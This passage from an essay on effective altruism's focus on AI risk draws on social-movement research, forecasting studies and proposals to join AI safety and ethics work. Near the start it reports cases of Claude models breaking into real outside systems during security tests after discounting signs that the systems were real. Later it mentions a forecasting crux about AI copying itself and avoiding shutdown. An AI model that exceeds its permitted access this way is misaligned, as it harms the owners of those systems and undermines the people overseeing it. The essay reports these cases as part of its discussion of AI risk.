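Events since March 2025 have mostly supported 80,000 Hours' view that AI would advance quickly. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also from November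 2026, forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development.

Evidence has also grown that such systems can act against their developers' wishes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Nobody died, and a reckless model is far from one that could kill everyone. But AI safety researchers had warned about this general kind of failure, and a person who gave AI more weight because of these cases would be responding to evidence.

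### Uncertainty, diminishing returns and deference

Fast progress doesn't show how dangerous AI is, or how much another safety researcher would help. The member who worked on AI told 80,000 Hours that forecasts had shortened, but that it was less obvious whether the case for an existential threat had become stronger. Nobody can measure whether $1 billion lowers the risk by one in 40,000, by a hundred times that, or not at all. Some members think that encouraging people to work at AI companies has helped to create the danger. In the same forum discussion, two people made different guesses about how much money can lower the risk, which neither could check. One judged that money spent on global health would probably do more good for people alive now, and the other thought that campaigning to pause AI would do far more.

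Some forecasters also expect advanced AI to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that AI's effects will be limited more by how fast people and organizations change than by what AI can do. These are good reasons not to plan as if disaster were certain by 2030, but weaker reasons to ignore AI, since most people would prepare for a danger that had a one in five chance of becoming possible within about two years.

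Diminishing returns are a better argument against putting everything into one cause. The first people to work on a problem can take the best opportunities, so later ones usually achieve less. Economists often model this by assuming that the good done rises with the logarithm of spending, which makes each dollar's effect inversely proportional to the total already spent. Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety are on course to grow about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. If it were the field's only funder, the next dollar in this model would do about a sixth as much good in 2026 as in 2024.

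The true fall is probably smaller, because faster progress may have made the problem more important and given researchers better systems to study. But the argument also applies to careers. One more applicant for a crowded AI safety programme may add little, whereas the only adviser on careers in nuclear security could have a large effect. 80,000 Hours itself doesn't think everyone who wants to do good should work on AI. And the average member already divides the movement's resources among several causes, which is roughly the right approach when returns diminish.

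Deference makes the agreement among members less informative than it looks. If many people reach the same conclusion independently, their errors tend to cancel out. If they read the same essays and trust the same experts, they may all make the same error. Statisticians can express this as a number of independent opinions:

independent opinions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of people and r is the correlation between their errors. If 1,000 members' errors have a correlation of 0.2, their average judgement is worth only about five independent opinions. The 0.2 is invented, and nobody has measured the real figure. But even a fairly low correlation can mean that a large consensus rests on a few people's reasoning.

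People defer to others on other causes too. Many donors to global health trust GiveWell's estimates, and people who dismiss AI risk often rely on colleagues who also dismiss it. Deference is a bigger problem for AI because estimates of its risk can't be checked against trials and death rates, as GiveWell's can. Outside experts could provide some independent judgment, but in the 2024 survey, members who rated AI highly were more likely than others to reject the idea that the movement should defer to mainstream experts. They may have good reasons, since many of those experts were slow to take advanced AI seriously. But if they trust outsiders less, they depend more on one another to notice their mistakes.

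## What keeps a movement's agenda open

A movement's agenda is open if its members can take up new problems and drop old ones as the evidence changes. This doesn't depend on how many problems are on the agenda, since a group can work on ten problems for decades without asking whether they are the right ones.

The American campaign against alcohol had a broad wing and a narrow one. Frances Willard, who led the Woman's Christian Temperance Union from 1879 to 1898, told its members to "do everything", and they also campaigned for women's votes and better prisons. The Anti-Saloon League, which began in 1893, campaigned only against alcohol. It would back a politician from either party, even one who drank, as long as he voted against the saloons. Historians give the league much of the credit for national prohibition, which the states ratified in 1919, although the union had spent decades preparing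 public opinion. But the league kept demanding strict enforcement as bootlegging spread in the 1920s, and it had little else to campaign for once the country repealed prohibition in 1933.

### Narrow groups and broad movements

Larger samples also suggest that focus helps an organization survive. Olzak and Johnson (2018), in *The Risk of Occupying a Broad Niche for Environmental Social Movement Organizations*, followed environmental groups over time and found that those working on several very different issues were significantly more likely to disband than specialists. They argue that a group with a distinct purpose can explain itself more easily. Larger groups also survived better, so a big, broad organization may still outlast a small, narrow one. The result doesn't prove that breadth causes groups to disband, because a failing group might add issues in the hope of finding new donors.

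*Competition and Resource Partitioning in Three Social Movement Industries*, an earlier study of peace, women's and environmental groups, complicates this. It reports that competition pushed groups to specialize in both their goals and their tactics, but that specialists were less likely to survive unless a few large organizations dominated their movement. Specialists may do best where big generalists already cover the common ground.

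A movement can also be broad even if each of its organizations is narrow. In *Niche Activism*, Levitsky (2007) describes groups that each concentrate on one task, such as litigation, lobbying or protest, and rely on the others for the rest. In *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement*, Olzak and Ryo found that Black civil rights organizations staged more protests when their goals were more diverse, and were more likely to get the policies they wanted when their tactics were more diverse.

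On this evidence, 80,000 Hours can concentrate on AI without closing effective altruism's agenda, provided other organizations cover the other causes. But the groups Levitsky describes need one another, as a protest organizer needs a lawyer when marchers are arrested. In effective altruism, by contrast, a malaria charity can do its work without any contact with an AI laboratory.

### Activists with more than one cause

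Some activists support several causes at once, and an organization can be built around more than one. Heaney and Rojas (2014), in *Hybrid activism*, studied the American movement against the wars that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call an organization hybrid if its identity spans two or more movements or issues. Code Pink, for example, combines feminism with opposition to war. People who had been active in other movements were more likely to join hybrid organizations than people who hadn't. Hybrid organizations were also more central in the movement's network of contacts and brought more people to demonstrations.

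This is evidence against the idea that a second cause always dilutes the first. It doesn't contradict Olzak and Johnson, who measured survival rather than turnout and found that the danger came from combining issues that were far apart. A union of illustrators or nurses that took up AI risk could reach people who would never read an AI safety forum, and those people would bring their other concerns.

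A second loyalty can also lead people to leave a movement. The same two researchers surveyed more than 5,000 demonstrators between 2007 and 2009 and found that Democrats largely stopped attending antiwar protests after Barack Obama's election, although the wars continued. Many had apparently been protesting against a Republican president as much as against the wars.

### The Sierra Club

The recent history of the Sierra Club, one of the oldest American environmental groups, is a warning about broadening an agenda. Fahrenthold and Brown (2025), in *The Sierra Club Embraced Social Justice. Then It Tore Itself Apart*, report that the club replaced its "singular focus on climate change" with a broader agenda and then suffered infighting. It has lost 60 per cent of the four million members and supporters it counted in 2019. It has also laid off staff three times since 2022 while trying to close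 a projected $40 million deficit, and its political giving has dropped.

Measuring from 2019 makes the fall look steeper. The Sierra Club reported 2.7 million members in 2017, so if it counted people the same way both times, it gained 1.3 million in about two years. Donald Trump was then in his first term, and many liberals were joining groups that opposed him. Some would probably have left after 2020 whatever the club did. Losing 60 per cent of four million leaves 1.6 million, which is still a very bad result, about 40 per cent below the 2017 figure. Working out how much of the loss came from the wider agenda would require the same figures for environmental groups that kept a narrow one.

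The club's founders wanted to protect the mountains of California in 1892, and it later added climate change to its agenda without falling apart. In 2017 it called adaptability "a survival skill for organizations". It had also once used a ballot to limit its agenda. In 1998 its members voted by about 60 to 40 per cent against campaigning for lower immigration, which some of them considered an environmental cause because immigration adds to the American population. The lack of an agreed way to choose among causes may have hurt the club more this time than the number of causes. Effective altruism has such a method, though its members disagree about the results.

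### Fewer labels

The simplest remedy is for individuals to keep the cause out of their identity. In a 2009 essay, "Keep Your Identity Small", the investor Paul Graham argued that people can't think clearly about anything that has become part of their identity, and so should let as few things into it as possible. He thought it might still be worth calling oneself a scientist, because the word doesn't commit anyone to a particular belief. By this reasoning, someone who works on AI risk for years without coming to identify as "an AI safety person" will find it easier to stop if the evidence changes.

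The experiment with gamers supports the first half of the argument, because those who identified most strongly as gamers were the most biased against research that threatened their group. The evidence that avoiding a label prevents this bias is weaker. In 2011 Christopher Bryan and colleagues reported that asking Americans about "being a voter" instead of "voting" raised turnout, which suggested that a label could change behaviour. A larger test by Alan Gerber and colleagues in 2016 found no such effect. Some people wear effective altruism's logo but don't call themselves effective altruists. Their friends, housing and grants may still depend on the community, and that probably affects what they feel able to say more than the label does.

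Graham's advice also has a drawback for campaigners, since people who identify with a cause are more willing to act on it. The advice suits a researcher or grant-maker, whose job is to judge evidence, better than someone trying to recruit people for a march.

### A question or an answer

In a 2014 forum post, Helen Toner, who later served on OpenAI's board, argued that effective altruism is a question, not an ideology. Feminism is the view that men and women should be equal, while effective altruism is the question of how a person can do the most good with what they have. On this view, any particular cause is only a current best guess, and members can abandon it without leaving the movement. Toner therefore discouraged people from calling themselves "effective altruists", because the label suggests they have already found the answer.

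James Fodor objected in 2019 that the movement is an ideology as well as a question. Its members share views about which problems deserve study, which methods to trust and which organizations to consult. A newcomer who asks how to do the most good soon hears the standard answers of global poverty, farmed animals and AI. Someone who proposed reforming the tax system, and defended the idea with history instead of cost-effectiveness estimates, would be asking Toner's question, but members might pay little attention. Fodor saw no shame in having an ideology, but he wanted members to admit it so that they could examine the assumptions behind it.

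Fodor is right about the movement as it exists, but Toner's proposal is about what the movement should aim for, so his objection does not defeat it. Defining the movement as a question does little by itself. It could help if members used the definition to hold organizations to account, for instance by asking what evidence would make them change their top cause. But it could also hide a narrowing of the agenda, because a group can keep calling itself a question even if it always gives the same answer.

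### Letting AI safety go its own way

Other members favor letting AI safety and effective altruism separate. At present, a student who worries about AI may pick up views on charity, diet and future generations from the people who offer training and jobs. If AI safety had its own clubs, conferences and name, the student could join without adopting those views, and so could conservatives or trade unionists who dislike effective altruism. Effective altruism could then treat AI as one cause among several.

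Olzak and Johnson's result gives this proposal some support, since malaria, battery cages and rogue AI are very distant from one another as issues. Separation has also begun without anyone deciding on it, as AI safety has drawn thousands of applicants, many with no tie to the older movement.

The main objection to separating AI safety from effective altruism is that each would lose something the other provides. AI safety workers who stop comparing causes may never ask whether their work is still the best use of their time. Effective altruism might lose some of the members who joined because of AI. Even after a separation, a foundation's staff would still have to decide how much each movement receives, as long as that one foundation funds much of both.

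### Worldview diversification

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, adopted a rule for that decision. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky explained the rule, called worldview diversification, in 2016. The foundation gives substantial money to each worldview it finds plausible, instead of giving everything to the one it ranks highest. A worldview here is a set of connected moral and factual beliefs, such as that people alive now matter most, that animals matter a great deal, or that the far future outweighs both.

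For example, suppose a donor has $100 million and is 90 per cent confident in a worldview on which a dollar does 1 unit of good if spent on health and none if spent on AI safety. The donor is 10 per cent confident in another worldview, on which a dollar does 1,000 units of good if spent on AI safety and none if spent on health.

- **Highest expected value:** a dollar for AI safety does 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 units on average, and a dollar for health does 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. All $100 million goes to AI safety.
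- **Shares in proportion to confidence:** $90 million goes to health and $10 million to AI safety.

The first method gives all the money to the worldview with the highest claimed stakes, even though the donor thinks that worldview is probably false. The second prevents this. Karnofsky also argued that the best opportunities within each worldview run out as funding grows, and that a foundation with expertise in several areas can change direction more easily.

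The shares are hard to justify, however. Nobody knows how to compare a unit of good in one worldview with a unit in another, and a donor's confidence in each worldview depends partly on temperament. Proportional shares are also only one possible rule, and Karnofsky did not commit the foundation to a formula. Several worldviews can also recommend the same cause. If AI might kill everyone alive within ten years, even someone who cares only about the present generation may put AI risk first. A budget divided among worldviews could then go mostly to one cause, and would stay varied only if the donor also allowed for being wrong about the facts.

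The evidence that the rule works comes mainly from the foundation that adopted it, where grants for health have grown alongside grants for AI safety. The donors' rising wealth could also explain that growth. A harder test of the rule will come if their fortune shrinks and the foundation can give more to one worldview's causes only by giving less to another's.

### Sceptics and worriers in the same project

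These remedies all assume that identity helps keep people from changing their minds about AI. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, brought together people with opposing views on AI risk for a two-month project to find out why they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an adversarial collaboration, a study that people on both sides of a dispute help to design or carry out.

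The organizers recruited 22 people. The 11 sceptics had each put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 per cent in an earlier tournament. Nine were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events, and two were experts in relevant fields. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other knowledgeable researchers, whom the organizers expected to put the risk above 10 per cent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended some of them.

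The sceptics first read a series of essays by Karnofsky and other material on AI risk. Over the next eight weeks, participants argued on a private forum and made forecasts. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two were required to summarize each other's views and look for cruxes. A crux is a question, usually one that events will answer by 2030, whose answer would change what someone believes about the longer-term risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

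Each participant estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years:

| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

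The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 points to 20, almost entirely because concerned participants became less worried. Six of them lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six credited events outside the project, saying that governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one more changed theirs only to correct a typing error.

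The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would worry more if this happened, and the concerned would worry less if it didn't. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow a typical pair's disagreement only from 22.7 points to about 21.5.

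### What the stalemate says about identity

Several findings suggest that the result wasn't tribalism. Participants could summarize the other side's arguments well, which is hard for people who refuse to listen. They also agreed about a lot. The median participant on each side saw around a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The median sceptic put the chance of a severe outcome, such as extinction or a halving of the population, at 30 per cent over the next thousand years, compared with 40 per cent for the concerned. Several sceptics considered even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe far too high.

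According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, much of the remaining disagreement between sceptics and people concerned about AI risk came from deeper assumptions. Sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted arguments with many steps. Concerned participants reasoned from cases in which a more intelligent species wiped out others, as humans did with many large mammals. People can hold either assumption without belonging to a group. One reader of the summary suggested that concerned people may need longer arguments simply because they predict a break with the past. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that people in AI safety have more to lose by changing their minds because they may be among the most important people in history if they are right.

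One result does suggest group influence. For both sides, a highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. This could reflect conformity or a sensible inference that trusted people who change their minds have learned something new. Rosenberg and colleagues think the inference is the more likely explanation, but they did not test this.

The design also made participants unlikely to change their estimates. The organizers chose people who disagreed strongly, and the sceptics had already kept their low estimates through an earlier tournament where they heard many arguments about AI. Labelling the groups "sceptic" and "concerned" could have created some group loyalty, as in Tajfel's experiments, but nobody measured how strongly participants identified with either side. A better test would leave some participants unlabelled, hide everyone's estimates from their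 peers, and compare how far labelled and unlabelled participants changed their estimates.

Stubbornness like this also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents on other subjects. About 34 per cent said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent said no one's had, and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

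### What happened afterwards

The earlier tournament, held in 2022, had produced the same stalemate on a larger scale. For four months, 169 people exchanged arguments about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, with incentives to persuade one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially changed the other side's views.

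Some of those forecasts can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares answers to 38 questions settled by mid-2025 and finds the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both were badly wrong about when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters expected it in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Neither group's record is therefore good enough to settle who is right about 2100.

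Events seem to have changed people's minds more than arguments did. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a regular panel of experts and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 both groups expected AI to have a larger impact than they had expected nine months earlier. A few weeks later, both thought it more likely than not that AI would cause a major harmful event by 2050, according to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The panel's members and questions differ from those of 2023, and a major harmful event is far less severe than extinction. But superforecasters probably would not have revised their views of AI so quickly if they held them out of loyalty to a sceptical camp.

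### Joining safety and ethics research

Sceptics and worriers at least disagree about the same question. AI safety and AI ethics researchers often work on different ones, and most of their co-authors come from their own side. Roytburg and Miller make three proposals for bringing them together:

- **Shared tests.** A benchmark could require a model to resist jailbreaks and treat social groups fairly at the same time, so that developers couldn't pass by doing only one.
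- **Shared venues.** Conferences could hold joint tracks that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both fields.
- **Shared methods.** Ethics researchers could use safety researchers' tools for examining a model's inner workings when they audit it for bias. Safety researchers could use methods from ethics for involving the public when they decide which human values a system should follow.

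Roytburg and Miller have not tested any of these. The best general evidence for shared venues is a 2006 meta-analysis of 515 studies by Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp, which found that contact between groups usually reduces prejudice. Less prejudice needn't mean more agreement, as the adversarial collaboration showed. Mixed panels could make publication harder if a safety reviewer wants a measurable result and an ethics reviewer wants to know who chose the measure. A conference could test this by sending the same papers to mixed and unmixed panels and comparing their decisions.

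Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas made a less demanding proposal in 2021. They borrowed the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who observed that people can agree to protect endangered species for quite different reasons. Stix and Maas suggest that researchers concerned with near-term harms and those concerned with long-term harms cooperate on selected policies while keeping their own views. For example, a law that gives outside auditors access to AI models would help both those who test for racial bias and those who test whether a model can design weapons.

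People can agree on a policy without sharing all their reasons for it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and scientific consensus that it is safe. The signatories included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. They almost certainly did not have all the same reasons. But signing takes little effort, and the signatories did not have to share a budget.

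Agreement between people who support a policy for different reasons is most fragile when someone has to set priorities. Auditors with time for only one test of a model must choose whether to check for bias or weapons risks. People worried about either could support Britain's AI institute until the government dropped bias from its work. Campaigners could guard against this by getting minimum commitments written into the law that creates a body like this, such as a fixed share of its staff for each kind of harm.
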